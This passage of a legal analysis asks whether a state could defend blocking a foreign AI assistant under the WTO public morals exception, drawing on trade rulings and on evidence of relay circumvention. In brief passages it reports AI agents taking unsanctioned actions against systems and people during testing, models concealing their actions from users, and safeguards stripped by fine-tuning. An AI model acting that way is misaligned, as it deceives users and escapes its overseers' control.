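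Help with weapons easily qualifies on both grounds, because protecting the population from mass killing is one of society's most fundamental interests and the moral standard against assisting it is very widely shared. The exceptions for health and security may also overlap here. State A's own test is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because "dangerous help" could mean anything from picking a lock to making a nerve agent, and thirty answers about locks would hardly be a serious threat to society.

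Deception is more difficult because it is unclear whose conduct is at issue. In *EC–Seal Products*, the conduct was clearly that of the people who killed the seals and the people who bought the skins. If an assistant gives a false answer because its training data contained an error, the fault is technical, like a thermometer's wrong reading. AI researchers also use the word "deception" for models that hide what they have done from their users. That is more troubling, but a panel would surely not want to decide whether a program can have the intentions that make a human liar blameworthy. A can avoid the question by objecting to the company's conduct instead. If the company sells an assistant that it knows misleads customers, A's consumer law probably already treats that as wrong.

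Loss of human control usually means that an AI system acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Not long ago B could have dismissed this as speculation, but Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers each published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. This evidence supports the claim that the threat is genuine, but it does not show that B's assistant poses it. The case is weaker for an assistant that can only write replies than for an agent that can run commands on other people's computers.

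A government could also treat loss of control as a moral matter. One argument is that a developer does wrong by risking other people's lives, even if nobody is hurt. Many legal systems already apply this standard to dangerous driving. Another argument is that people should, on principle, keep authority over machines. Some religious and political communities may sincerely hold this view, and that could be enough under the gambling panel's definition.

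In any of these cases, A should not defend its order on the ground that the model is "misaligned". A model that refuses harmless requests, or writes five paragraphs when its developer wanted two, also fails to behave as intended, but nobody considers this immoral or a threat to society. A needs to identify in the order the wrong that people are committing or the interest under threat.

### Objecting to how a model was made

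All six harms could happen to people in A. A might also object to a model because of how its developer built it, even if the model behaves well in A. For example, B's assistant might pass every test even though the company endangered the public by training it without the most basic precautions.

The seal ruling is the best precedent for such an objection, because a sealskin coat does not harm its buyer. Shortly after the panel report, Opinio Juris' *Morality Play at the WTO* (2013) asked whether a state may ban a product because the way it was made offends the state's own idea of public morals. It reported that the panel had said "a resounding yes". Marwell notes that scholars had already proposed using the exception this way, for instance to keep out textiles made by children.

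The panel found two parts to the European concern. One was the inhumane killing itself. The other was that European consumers took part in, and were exposed to, the economic activity that sustained the market for the products, which the panel called "abetting". A could similarly argue that its residents' subscriptions pay for reckless development, and that many of them do not want to be involved. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2021), a book chapter on trade sanctions over AI, applies the same idea to exports, suggesting that a government may restrict them so that its citizens do not abet another state's abuses. The chapter is mainly concerned with state surveillance, but its reasoning would also apply to a commercial developer.

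The analogy is weaker on proof. The EU could cite a large body of animal welfare law. According to Schwab and colleagues, no jurisdiction they studied outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. A government may set different levels of protection for similar concerns, but if it has never required developers to test anything, a panel may doubt that its society regards untested development as wrong. Recklessness is also harder to observe than seal hunting methods because much of the conduct takes place inside a company.

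The law is also unsettled on whether a state may protect its morals against conduct abroad. The EU's rules covered hunts "within and outside the Community". The Appellate Body recognised that Article XX(a) might contain an implied territorial limit, but declined to decide because the parties agreed that the link between the hunts and the EU was sufficient. It had avoided a similar question under the conservation exception in an earlier dispute over shrimp fishing, because the endangered animals migrated and had a sufficient connection with the United States. Unlike Canada and Norway, B would probably dispute the link. A could answer that its own consumers pay for the development and, if the danger crosses borders, that its population is at risk.

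### How far scholars would stretch the exception

*Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* finds it "very likely" that any society imposing AI sanctions has concerns about fundamental rights or national security, and that these concerns count as public morals there. It suggests that a government could prove this with constitutional laws or parliamentary records. This helps a government that wants to block unsafe foreign AI, but the chapter's main examples are measures against other governments' surveillance and propaganda, such as the US proposal in July 2020 to ban TikTok. Its conclusion extends naturally to an assistant that digitally undresses women in photographs or profiles users by race, but less easily to one that is merely unreliable. The chapter also assumes for the sake of argument that the sanction passes the remaining tests.

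*International Trade Law and Data Ethics* is closer to AI safety. It argues that a government could present algorithmic accountability and ethical design as part of its public policy on protecting consumers and social order. It also argues that a rule requiring companies to open their code to inspection, so that regulators can check whether the code discriminates against minorities, would qualify under both public morals and public order. It expects panels to try to interpret the exception in a way that respects international human rights, but does not expect them to use it to enforce those rights.

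Liu and Lin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Trade Governance*, expect AI rules to rest on different local values and public morals, and to cause trade friction that the drafters of today's agreements did not foresee. They give the example that countries may disagree about how a runaway car with an automated driving system should behave when it cannot avoid hurting someone. They accept that human rights offer a promising baseline for many, but want the trading system to defer more to local values and be cautious about harmonising rules.

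Liu and Lin note that groups within one country may also disagree about the runaway car, which is a problem for governments that rely on deference. A government that claims to speak for its nation's morals would need to show that its institutions have adopted one of the competing views. If A's parliament was split over whether chatbots should answer questions about drugs and never passed a law, B could fairly say that A was still debating the question and had not adopted a standard.

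### Censorship in the name of safety

The concept of public morals is broad enough that a government could use it to excuse censorship. Suppose a government sends a foreign assistant 200 questions about a banned religion or a massacre the government denies, counts every truthful answer as a failure, and blocks the assistant as unsafe. The government might well succeed on the seal panel's two questions, because its laws and parliamentary record would show that the concern exists, and officials could say that insulting the nation is wrong by their society's values. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* accepts that a state that wants to control what its residents do online could argue that restrictions on data were needed for public order.

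Serpin thinks that procedural safeguards in the public morals exception limit its abuse. She disagrees with commentators who think *EC–Seal Products* left the exception without boundaries, so that governments can pass off protectionism as morality. She also thinks the WTO would lose legitimacy if it did not let its diverse Members define their own morals. After the earlier gambling ruling, Marwell similarly proposed letting governments define morals broadly, then examining closely whether they had chosen the least trade-restrictive means and whether they discriminated. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* relies on the same later steps and adds that protectionist measures will usually fall on "like" products.

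This is a fairly convincing answer to concerns about protectionism. Rangel's count of failed defences suggests that the exceptions are difficult to invoke successfully. Panels also ruled against the United States in public morals disputes in 2020 and 2026. A government that blocked a foreign assistant to help a local competitor would have to explain why the competitor's product was acceptable, and describing the ban in moral terms would not make that easier.

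The later steps of the legal test are much less convincing as an answer to censorship, because they examine how a ban affects trade and whether it treats suppliers fairly. A censor can do well on both if it blocks domestic and foreign AI assistants alike and no milder measure would suppress the same answers. China lost *China–Audiovisual* but remained free to reject films and books it found objectionable.

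A panel could reject political censorship as a moral concern only by judging the values themselves, which tribunals have so far avoided. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* argues that WTO tribunals have neither the capacity nor the mandate to choose a Member's ethical framework for data, even when international norms would lead to better results. It proposes instead that panels ask experts whether a measure can technically achieve its aim. This test would catch an AI safety rule that made no one safer, but a filter that reliably removed every mention of the massacre would pass it.

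## Whether the ban was designed to protect those morals

Before panels consider whether a measure is necessary, they usually ask whether the government designed it to protect the morals it cites. State A could prove that its society condemns helping poisoners and still fail at this step if it actually blocked State B's assistant to help a local company grow.

### A low threshold

The leading ruling is *Colombia–Textiles* (2016), which concerned tariffs on textiles, clothing and shoes that Colombia defended as a way to combat money laundering. The Appellate Body held that a panel should examine a measure's content, structure and expected operation, and that the measure passes if it is "not incapable of" protecting the moral. It did not consider this step particularly demanding. A later panel report, *United States — Tariff Measures on Certain Goods from China* (2020), adds that the double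 negative seems to place most of the burden on the complaining government, which would have to show that the measure could not protect the moral at all.

A is very likely to pass that test, because a block makes it at least somewhat harder for people in A to get dangerous help from the assistant. The Appellate Body has also warned panels not to stop at this step if they would miss evidence that emerges only when they study necessity.

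Panels decide for themselves what a measure is for by looking at the law's text, its legislative history and how it works. The law does not have to mention morals. China argued that the American tariff notices' failure to mention morals proved they had no moral aim, but the 2020 panel replied that the omission did not settle the matter.

The date of a government's evidence can matter as much as its content. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), an analysis for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, describes how the first panel in the Colombian dispute treated Colombia's evidence. The panel found no reference to money laundering in the decree or its legal bases. Colombia argued that this meant little, since not every legal system expects a law to state its purpose, but the supporting statements it produced dated from after the dispute had begun. The Appellate Body later modified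 the panel's report, so the panel's strict approach is not definitive. But a minister in A who first mentions child safety after B has complained should expect the same scepticism.

### Tariffs chosen for their economic effects

In 2018 the United States put an extra duty of 25% on Chinese goods in 818 tariff categories, worth about $34 billion a year, and later extended extra duties to goods worth about $200 billion a year. It accused China of stealing American technology or forcing companies to hand it over, and argued that this offended American standards of right and wrong, including norms against theft and unfair competition. The panel accepted that such norms could be public morals "at least at a conceptual level".

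China said that a measure must target goods that contain or embody something offensive, as a pornographic film does. The United States said that it could put tariffs on any Chinese goods if this pushed China to change its behaviour. The panel declined to choose between these views in the abstract. It also doubted that a separate design test would help in this case, so it turned to whether the tariffs were necessary and looked for a "genuine relationship of ends and means" between the tariffs and the morals.

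The panel rejected the defence, in large part because of how the duties were designed. According to the WTO report, American officials started with products that had benefited from Chinese industrial policy. They removed those whose taxation might disrupt the US economy, ranked the rest by their likely effect on American consumers, and chose those with the lowest impact. The list included fish, cosmetics and textiles, which had no clear connection to the conduct that the United States condemned. Companies could also ask for an exclusion, and officials would consider whether the product was available only from China and whether the duty would cause severe economic harm. Two products made with the same objectionable practices could therefore be treated differently, and the United States did not explain how this fitted its moral aim. Nor did it claim that all the goods in the second, larger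 group had benefited from those practices.

A state could make the same mistake with AI. Suppose state A believes state B lets developers train dangerous models without precautions, and blocks every AI service from B, including a harmless translation tool, until B passes a law requiring precautions. The 2020 panel did not rule out using trade restrictions to influence another government. But state A would have to explain how blocking the translation tool protects its morals, which would be difficult if it had exempted the services its own businesses could not replace.

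### The clean energy ruling of 2026

The most recent ruling on public morals is the least favourable to governments that mix moral claims with industrial policy. In March 2024 China complained about tax credits under the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, and a panel ruled on 30 January 2026. A renewable energy project could claim a basic credit wherever its steel came from, and a bonus if all its structural steel and iron was American and a minimum share of its manufactured components was too. That minimum started at 40% and rose to 55%.

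The United States did not deny that the bonus broke trade rules. It relied entirely on GATT Article XX(a), arguing that China had come to dominate renewable energy through immoral conduct and that the bonus protected Americans' morals by reducing their reliance on China. The panel rejected this defence. The United States appealed in February 2026, which keeps the report from taking effect, but later panels may still find the panel's reasoning persuasive.

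Zhou, a law professor at Chongqing University, writes in *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*, a commentary on the ruling, that the United States claimed norms against forced labour, theft, unfair competition and coercion as public morals. The panel accepted the first two, which China did not dispute.

The unfair competition claim failed because it was broader than the laws the United States cited. The Sherman Act and the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibit particular anti-competitive practices by businesses, but the United States objected to a much wider range of Chinese "non-market" conduct. The panel would not extend the moral beyond what those statutes covered, though it left open the possibility that a government could show a broader moral by identifying values common to several laws. The coercion claim also failed, because the United States never made clear what that moral prohibited.

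American officials had also described many of their concerns as economic or as matters of security, and the panel did not accept those as moral concerns. It agreed with the 2020 panel that a moral norm can have economic aspects, as a norm against theft does. But the government must show that it considers the conduct wrong and not just costly.

China used the United States' own record against it, submitting evidence of American subsidies, of executive orders that sought "dominance" in energy and artificial intelligence, and of a law meant to restore American leadership in semiconductors. According to Naidu, this evidence made the panel doubt that Americans share a single, general moral objection to everything that could be called non-market conduct. Galbraith and Wu (2026), in *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*, go further and treat consistency as "a condition of moral credibility".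 That may be too strong as a general rule, because societies often fall short of standards they sincerely hold. The panel was concerned with whether this particular standard existed at all. In its *Closing Statement of the United States* (2025), the Office of the US Trade Representative had called the morals "deeply held and enduring" and traced them to the Constitution and statutes. But a panel can accept that Americans dislike cheating and still doubt that they consider state support for industry immoral.

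### Why two accepted morals were not enough

Forced labour and theft counted as matters of public morals, so the United States could still have won if it had designed the bonus to protect people from complicity in them, but the panel found that it had not. Zhou reports that the panel considered an explicit reference to morals relevant but not essential. The Act referred explicitly to economic and security concerns but not to morals. The panel also read statements by the secretaries of commerce and the treasury and by senators. According to Naidu, these officials and senators spoke of energy security, supply chains and domestic manufacturing, and none presented the law in moral terms.

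The way the bonus worked was even more damaging to the US defence. A project built with Chinese steel still received the basic credit, so the United States was subsidising purchases it said were immoral. The rule for manufactured components allowed up to 45% of them to come from China. The steel rule also excluded steel from Canada, Japan and the EU, although the United States believed they shared its views on forced labour and theft. Galbraith and Wu quote the panel's finding that the steel requirement "does not, and cannot, express any kind of moral disapprobation".

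Summaries of the ruling differ on whether the panel also decided that the bonus was unnecessary. Kanth (2026), in *US slams WTO after losing major clean energy dispute to China*, reports that the United States failed to show that the credits were "measures necessary for the protection of public morals". Zhou states that the panel did not go on to examine necessity, as do Galbraith and Wu. These accounts are compatible if Kanth is using the treaty's wording to report that the defence as a whole failed. A measure that the government did not design to protect morals cannot be "necessary to protect" them, so the panel could reject the defence without weighing the bonus's effects or comparing it with alternatives. The ruling is therefore a precedent on design but gives little guidance on necessity.

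It is less clear how the ruling fits with *Colombia–Textiles*. A bonus for American steel is arguably "not incapable" of reducing purchases of goods made with forced labour, since some buyers would switch away from Chinese suppliers. But the panel distinguished a measure's possible effects from the government's purpose in adopting it. Galbraith and Wu think the panel chose a deeper inquiry over the bare "not incapable" test. If later panels agree, the design step will become a serious obstacle. If they return to the Appellate Body's wording, most of the same evidence will be considered under the necessity test instead, as it was in 2020. A cautious government would prepare for the stricter design test.

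### What a drafter would write

State A might block B's assistant under either of two laws, both invented for this comparison. The first is the AI Leadership Act, whose preamble is about technological leadership, dependence on a rival power and the need for national champions. Ministers promote it as a way to keep AI jobs at home. The Act lets a regulator block "unsafe" foreign models but does not define "unsafe". In a dispute, A's lawyers would probably plead child protection and find almost nothing in the record to support it. They would be in much the same position as the lawyers who defended the clean energy bonus.

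The AI Harms Act might begin like this:

> The purpose of this Act is to prevent AI services from helping anyone to abuse a child or to kill large numbers of people. The regulator shall prohibit any service, wherever its developer operates, that gives such help in response to more than 2% of the requests in the published test.

The first sentence identifies the wrong, and the second connects the ban to it. The words "wherever its developer operates" matter because a panel would look for signs that A objected to the model's nationality rather than its behaviour. The 2% figure is only an illustration, but if A adopted it and the published test were the one the regulator has already run, A would have to remove its own company's assistant along with B's.

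The drafter would also want a parliamentary committee to set out the moral case before the law passed, citing A's existing laws against child abuse and against helping to make weapons. The committee should not claim much more than those laws support, because the United States did so on unfair competition and failed. The regulator should then give written reasons for each order, stating which harm it found, so that A does not have to reconstruct them after B complains.

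A's ministers can still discuss economics. An impact assessment can estimate what the ban will cost businesses, and some legislators will inevitably say that it is good for local firms. In the clean energy dispute, the panel found no moral framing in the officials' statements, so a mixed record would be easier to defend. But a government that mentioned child protection once in 200 pages about competitiveness would still struggle to show that the ban was designed to protect morals.

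Security language does less harm to A's defense if the ban covers a service, because A can then also plead public order. But "technological leadership" does not clearly fit that exception either, since a country does not face a serious threat to a fundamental interest merely because it buys its chatbots from abroad.

This attention to the record favours governments with experienced trade lawyers and can disadvantage countries that write short laws and keep few records of debates, which was more or less Colombia's complaint. It can also create difficulties for a government that inherits a law. Naidu reports the view of Todd Tucker, of the Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank, that conservation or health would have been a more plausible defence of the clean energy credits. Tucker thinks the Trump administration preferred losing on morals to defending climate policies it was trying to dismantle.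 A future government in A might similarly have to defend an AI ban whose real purpose it dislikes.

### When the wording is right and the structure is wrong

Any government that knows what panels look for can put child protection in a preamble. If A copied the purpose clause of the AI Harms Act into the AI Leadership Act and changed nothing else, a panel would compare the stated purpose with what the law does, and several of the law's features could count against A.

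The law might apply only to foreign models, or lift the ban when a foreign company moves its data centre to A. Moving a data centre creates local jobs but does not make a model less likely to explain how to produce a nerve agent. The law might exempt foreign models that have no domestic competitor, which would resemble the American exclusions for goods available only from China. Or it might allow a local app to use B's model as long as half of the app's software came from A, although the local software would not make the model's help with weapons any more tolerable. Such a rule would be hard to distinguish from the one that let a wind farm use up to 45% Chinese components.

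A ban has one advantage over the American bonus, because prohibiting something is an ordinary way of treating it as wrong. A tax credit for companies that choose domestic models would be much closer to the measure that failed, since it would leave the supposedly dangerous foreign models on sale. The same is true of a ban that stopped schools from using B's assistant but let ministries keep it because it was cheaper. A could defend that exemption if the ban was meant to protect children, but not if it was meant to prevent mass killing.

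The structure of the order against B's assistant also matters, because A left a domestic assistant with nearly the same score on sale. This probably makes little difference under the "not incapable" test, since the block still removes one source of dangerous help. Under the stricter approach of 2026, A would need to show that, before it knew which company would fall on which side, it had a reason to draw the line between the two scores.

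Subsidising its own AI industry would not necessarily undermine A's case. American support for AI and semiconductors hurt the United States' case because the moral it claimed was about state intervention in markets. A government can fund a national chatbot and sincerely believe that no chatbot should help someone poison people. The subsidy becomes a problem if the national chatbot also gives that help and the government knows it. If A claimed that it was wrong to release any powerful model without independent testing, B would surely ask whether the model A subsidised had been independently tested.

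## How much a ban must contribute to its aim

A ban designed to protect public morals may barely protect them, because users get around it or move to something just as bad. A tribunal applying the necessity test therefore considers how much the ban contributes to its aim, along with how important the aim is and how much the ban restricts trade. If the ban still looks necessary, the tribunal compares it with less restrictive alternatives.

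### Weighing without numbers

In *Korea–Beef* (2001), the WTO Appellate Body set out factors for judging whether a trade measure is "necessary", and it has repeated them in later disputes. South Korea made small shops choose between selling Korean beef and selling imported beef, and said that this stopped dishonest shopkeepers from passing off cheap imports as Korean. The Appellate Body held that a "necessary" measure need not be indispensable, but must be much closer to indispensable than to merely "making a contribution to" its aim. A measure is easier to defend the more important its aim is, the more it contributes to that aim, and the less it restricts imports. Korea lost because it had not shown that ordinary policing, which it used against similar fraud with other products, would fail for beef.

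A panel examines each factor separately and then considers them all together, without putting numbers on them. The WTO Appellate Body called this exercise "holistic" in *EC–Seal Products*. It gives panels a lot of discretion and makes their decisions hard to predict.

State A should be able to show that its aim is important. The panel in *China–Audiovisual* placed public morals "among the most important values or interests" that governments pursue. In the seal dispute, Canada accepted that public morals matter in principle but denied that the particular concern at issue was important. The Appellate Body rejected Canada's complaint about how the panel had handled that question. State B would probably have no more success if it argued that A's worries about chatbots were minor, although a panel might give more weight to concerns about nerve agents than to concerns about picking locks.

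A should prepare to defend the block as a total ban, because B's company has lost the entire market in A. A would point out that it has blocked one assistant and that other foreign companies can still sell theirs. But when the panel in *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* (2007) described an import ban as "as trade-restrictive as can be", it was considering only the tyres that Brazil kept out, not the whole tyre trade.

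### From tyres to seals

*Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* is the leading ruling on what a total ban must achieve. A retreaded tyre is a worn tyre with a new tread, and it wears out sooner than a new tyre. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres because mosquitoes that carry dengue and malaria breed in discarded tyres, which also give off toxic smoke when they burn. The European Communities objected that the panel had not calculated how many fewer waste tyres the ban would produce.

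The WTO Appellate Body held that the panel did not have to calculate how much Brazil's import ban contributed to its aim, although it thought that estimates would have been "very useful". It also said that a panel would find it difficult to call an import ban necessary unless the ban was "apt to make a material contribution" to its aim. Brazil argued that even a small contribution should count because it wanted to reduce the risk as far as possible. The Appellate Body disagreed, saying that a "marginal or insignificant" contribution was not enough. A country that blocks a foreign AI service would therefore gain little by announcing that it wants as few harmful answers as possible.

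Brazil succeeded on this point because drivers would replace the imports either with new tyres, which last longer, or with tyres that Brazilian companies had retreaded from used local ones, which would otherwise have become waste. The panel checked that Brazil could retread its own used tyres and that companies were already retreading at least some of them. According to USTR's *Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres*, the Appellate Body upheld the finding that the ban was necessary, though Brazil still lost under the opening clause.

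In *China–Audiovisual*, China could not show a comparable link between public morals and its rule that importers be state-owned. Even if reviewing foreign books protects morals, it is not obvious why a state-owned company would be better at spotting objectionable ones. The Appellate Body also reversed a finding that China's state plan for the number and location of importers was apt to make a material contribution to protecting public morals. A rule that admitted only foreign AI models with a local business partner would have a similar weakness, since a partner does not make a model safer.

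The panel in *EC–Seal Products* read the Brazilian ruling as requiring any ban to make at least a material contribution. The WTO Appellate Body said this was a mistake. Contribution is only one factor in the weighing, so it makes no sense to fix a required level in advance. The EU's rules still passed the necessity test, even though the panel had found only that they were capable of making, and did make, "some contribution" to addressing the public's concerns.

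A total ban is still harder to defend than a mild restriction, because it restricts trade so severely that a government usually needs a larger contribution to outweigh the restriction. The Appellate Body repeated its earlier remark about bans and explained it as an observation about this difficulty. A government that bans a service outright would be unwise to rely on "some contribution", because in the seal case the EU's aim was important, its rules allowed some seal products in, and better evidence was hard to find.

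### When an argument can replace figures

The Brazilian ruling allows a government to defend a ban with "qualitative reasoning based on a set of hypotheses", provided it has tested them and supported them with evidence. This is most useful when effects take years to appear, as with measures against global warming, or when a ban is one part of a larger policy and nobody can isolate its effect. Brazil also banned imports of used tyres and made manufacturers and importers dispose of five waste tyres for every four new ones. The Appellate Body considered these measures together as one strategy.

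The EU's trade data in the seal dispute left out most seal products other than skins, and after 2006 did not record raw skins separately either. Imports from Canada and Norway had fallen, but the panel could not tell from these data how far the ban had reduced the number of seals killed. The Appellate Body thought it was "not clear that the Panel could have done more".

A could make a similar argument in the first months of a block, when nobody knows how many users will switch to another assistant. That argument would be harder to make two years later, because A's regulator can count app downloads, survey users and ask network operators how much traffic goes to the blocked service. A panel would probably be less forgiving of missing data that A could easily have collected.

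How much evidence A needs also depends on which moral concern it cites. The seal panel relied entirely on the design and expected operation of the rules when it assessed the EU public's unease about taking part in the seal market as consumers. A can argue that a block ends most of its residents' payments for reckless development, if that is its concern. But if it wants fewer people to get help with poisoning someone, it has to show what users do once the assistant is gone.

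### How a block leaks

Users can get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server in another country so that they appear to be in that country. VPNs are cheap and take little skill to use. Country A can order local network operators to block the assistant's address, but when someone uses a VPN, the operators see only a connection to the VPN.

Resellers make this even easier by buying accounts abroad and selling access to people who cannot open their own. The best evidence comes from China, where the American developer Anthropic does not allow use of its Claude models. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports research by the security company Team Cymru on relay servers, which pool many accounts and give each customer a separate key. The developer sees only the relay, not its customers. Most of the relays run one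 of two programs that a single programmer publishes openly, and the newer one includes billing for each user. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes reports that two large companies, Ant Group and ByteDance, gained access through overseas entities and cloud services.

The Chinese government has also tried to stop the trade. In June 2026 its security ministry warned developers about relay services, citing privacy breaches and illicit trading of data (Jiang 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). In August the government acted against domestic resellers of foreign models. The American developer was also putting pressure on the resellers by improving its detection of unauthorised users.

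The resellers were still in business afterwards. Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later found more than 80,000. The relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of the 10,867, so a regulator could not shut down most of them by acting against one host. In late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to a single cluster of 304 relays hosted in the United States. In October, The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* described an office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other foreign models.

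This evidence does not prove that the August action failed. Nobody has published comparable counts of relays from before and after it, and the count may have risen partly because the researchers kept looking. A relay may also serve one person or thousands, so the figure of 80,000 relays is a poor guide to the share of Chinese users who get through. The researchers could not read the traffic, and they suspected that some came from companies copying the models' abilities rather than from ordinary users. The evidence suggests that policing resellers is a continuing job, and that a state acting alone can't easily reach relays hosted abroad.

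A would have some advantages over China. A's residents can legally use a domestic assistant that is probably about as good, so fewer would pay a reseller. But Anthropic wants to keep unauthorised users in China out, while B's company may be happy to keep its customers in A. A panel might not count every leak against A if A was trying to stop them. Some companies in Brazil won court orders allowing them to import used tyres despite the ban, and the government fought these orders with mixed results. The Appellate Body still found that the ban on retreaded tyres contributed to its aim. If A knew about local resellers and left them alone, B could fairly question how much the block mattered to A.

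Downloaded models are harder to police because users can run them without contacting the company. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) notes that free programs now run compressed models on ordinary computers, and cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that training on a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. A user who moves from the website to a modified copy may therefore get a more dangerous model than the one A blocked.

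Gomes argues more generally that restricting AI without offering a supervised alternative pushes people into places where nobody can monitor them. His evidence is suggestive but indirect. Much of it concerns chip smuggling, and he also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. An organisation counts towards that 69% even if only one employee is involved, so the survey is not evidence that most people ignore such rules. B could still use the argument to damaging effect, because it suggests that the block makes A less safe. Canada and Norway made a comparable claim in the seal dispute, saying that the EU's rules could bring in more products from hunts with poor animal welfare, but the Appellate Body still found the rules necessary.

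### One million users

The effect of the block depends on how many people keep using B's assistant and on what everyone else does. Suppose the assistant had 1,000,000 users in A before the block. Of these, 200,000 keep access through VPNs or resellers, and the other 800,000 either stop using chatbots or switch to the domestic assistant. B's assistant complies with 15% of dangerous requests and the domestic one with 12%. In the table, each user makes one dangerous request.

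| Case | Keep access | Switch | Stop | Harmful answers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the block | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 150,000 | – |
| Some users stop | 200,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 90,000 | 40% |
| Nobody stops | 200,000 | 800,000 | 0 | 126,000 | 16% |
| Nobody stops and nothing leaks | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 120,000 | 20% |
| Nobody stops, and the domestic assistant complies with only 2% | 200,000 | 800,000 | 0 | 46,000 | 69% |

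Users who stop using AI assistants no longer receive harmful answers, but those who switch to the domestic assistant receive only a fifth fewer. If nobody stops, even a perfect block can reduce harmful answers by at most 20%. A would achieve far more by making the domestic assistant safer than by trying to stop VPN use. Cutting the rate at which that assistant complies with harmful requests to 2% would raise the reduction from 16% to 69%, even if just as many users evaded the block. Brazil's tyre ban passed the contribution test because the replacement tyres produced less waste. A's domestic assistant is nearly as unsafe as the one it replaces, and if better testing showed that the two were equally dangerous, switching would not reduce harm at all.

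A 40% reduction would probably count as material, while a 16% reduction is more doubtful. It is not obviously "marginal or insignificant", and the seal panel accepted a contribution it could not measure at all. But A would be closing its market completely to one company for a fairly small improvement, and a slight error in the test figures could account for most of that improvement.

Assuming that all users make equally many dangerous requests also favors A, because people who want dangerous help have more reason than others to get around the block. If the 200,000 users who keep access made half of all dangerous requests, the reduction would fall from 40% to 25% in the case where some users stop, and from 16% to 10% in the case where nobody does.

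How much a block achieves when some people can get around it depends on the harm. If A wants to protect children from chatbots that encourage them to hurt themselves, the block could help many of them, because most children at risk probably use whatever assistant is easiest to find. If A wants to prevent mass killing, the danger comes from a few determined people, who are the most likely to buy access from a reseller or download the weights. A could argue that preventing even one attack would justify the block, but it would still need evidence that the block might stop such a person, because an important aim cannot justify a measure that does nothing to achieve it.

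### Banning imports together or alone

The most developed proposal for using trade bans to enforce AI safety relies on joint action by many states. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, for how well they oversee AI developers. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them. A country might have to adopt these bans itself to be certified. Every country would then have a reason to join, because it would otherwise lose access to the participants' markets.

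In a short appendix, Trager and colleagues consider whether such bans would be legal. They rely mainly on the exceptions for life, health and security, but their reasoning is relevant to public morals because the health exception also requires a measure to be "necessary". They think the importance of the aim is safe to assume, but that the contribution of the controls and the availability of alternatives would depend on the details. They conclude that the controls would probably pass the necessity test, "as long as they are effective at mitigating risks from AI", because the controls would follow internationally agreed standards.

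That condition assumes the contribution that a government would have to prove. The evidence from similar schemes is also mixed. Trager and colleagues report that compliance with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But they acknowledge that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess. A panel would want to know whether an AI ban reduced harm, not just whether other governments had passed the right laws.

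A large group of states can still reasonably expect a ban to lead a developer to fix an unsafe model. If they all banned the model, the developer would lose so many customers that fixing it might be cheaper than accepting the ban. The fix would protect everyone, including people who use VPNs to get around the ban. The agreed standard would also help show that the group had tested its reasoning and was not simply protecting local companies.

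A state acting alone has neither advantage. If A's million users are only 1% of the company's customers, the company may do without them. A also has to defend its own standard, and B can point out that no other government has adopted it. If A copied the proposal's ban on whole countries, it would also have to justify blocking B's safe models, and with a small market it could hardly claim to be putting pressure on B's government.

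The United States and the EU could exert more pressure on their own. Trager and colleagues note that the United States already assesses other countries' aviation safety through its own programme. But that programme judges countries by international aviation standards, and AI has no comparable standards yet. Until it does, a smaller state would have a better chance with a narrow ban on a particular model that the developer could get lifted by passing a published test.

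## Whether a less restrictive measure would do

Even a very effective ban fails the necessity test if the government could have achieved the same level of protection while restricting trade less. This may be the hardest part of State A's defence, because a chat assistant is unusually easy to change. State B's company could add a filter, check its users' ages or submit to testing, and B will argue that A should have required one of these instead of blocking the service.

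### Who has to name the alternative

Under the *US–Gambling* ruling, once the blocking country has made an initial case that its block is necessary, it only has to answer the alternatives that the complaining country names. The block counts as necessary if each alternative either is not reasonably available or would leave more risk than the blocking country accepts.

Antigua gained little from this exchange because it had not proposed much. It complained on appeal that the panel had examined only the alternatives Antigua had expressly identified, and that it had never had a proper chance to answer the American defence. The WTO's Appellate Body saw no reason for the panel to have looked for other alternatives. B should therefore make its proposal early, and in enough detail for a panel to compare it with the block.

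The gambling panel had relied on only one alternative, talks with Antigua, because it believed that a government must have "explored and exhausted" every lawful option before adopting a ban. The United States replied that necessity depends on the measure itself, not on what the government did beforehand. The Appellate Body rejected talks as an alternative because they are a process whose uncertain outcome cannot be compared with a ban. It added that the American promise to open the sector had no bearing on whether the ban was necessary to protect morals.

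A can therefore block B's assistant without negotiating first. But if the company later offers a filter that negotiations might have produced, A has to address the offer, because a panel can compare the filter with the ban.

The gambling panel also disregarded measures that did not address the special problems of remote betting, including the speed and volume of transactions, the near anonymity of customers and the isolation in which they gamble. A could argue much the same about a chatbot that anyone can consult alone. But the comparison is limited, because a bet can look ordinary even when a child or a money launderer places it, whereas the wording of a dangerous request often reveals the danger. The company processes every request on its own servers and can refuse the dangerous ones as they arrive.

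A panel would probably want to know what B's company in particular could do. Antigua objected that the panel ignored evidence about Antiguan betting firms, and the Appellate Body answered that the American concern was remote betting from anywhere. A could not rely on that answer, because its concern is one assistant's test score.

### When cost is an excuse

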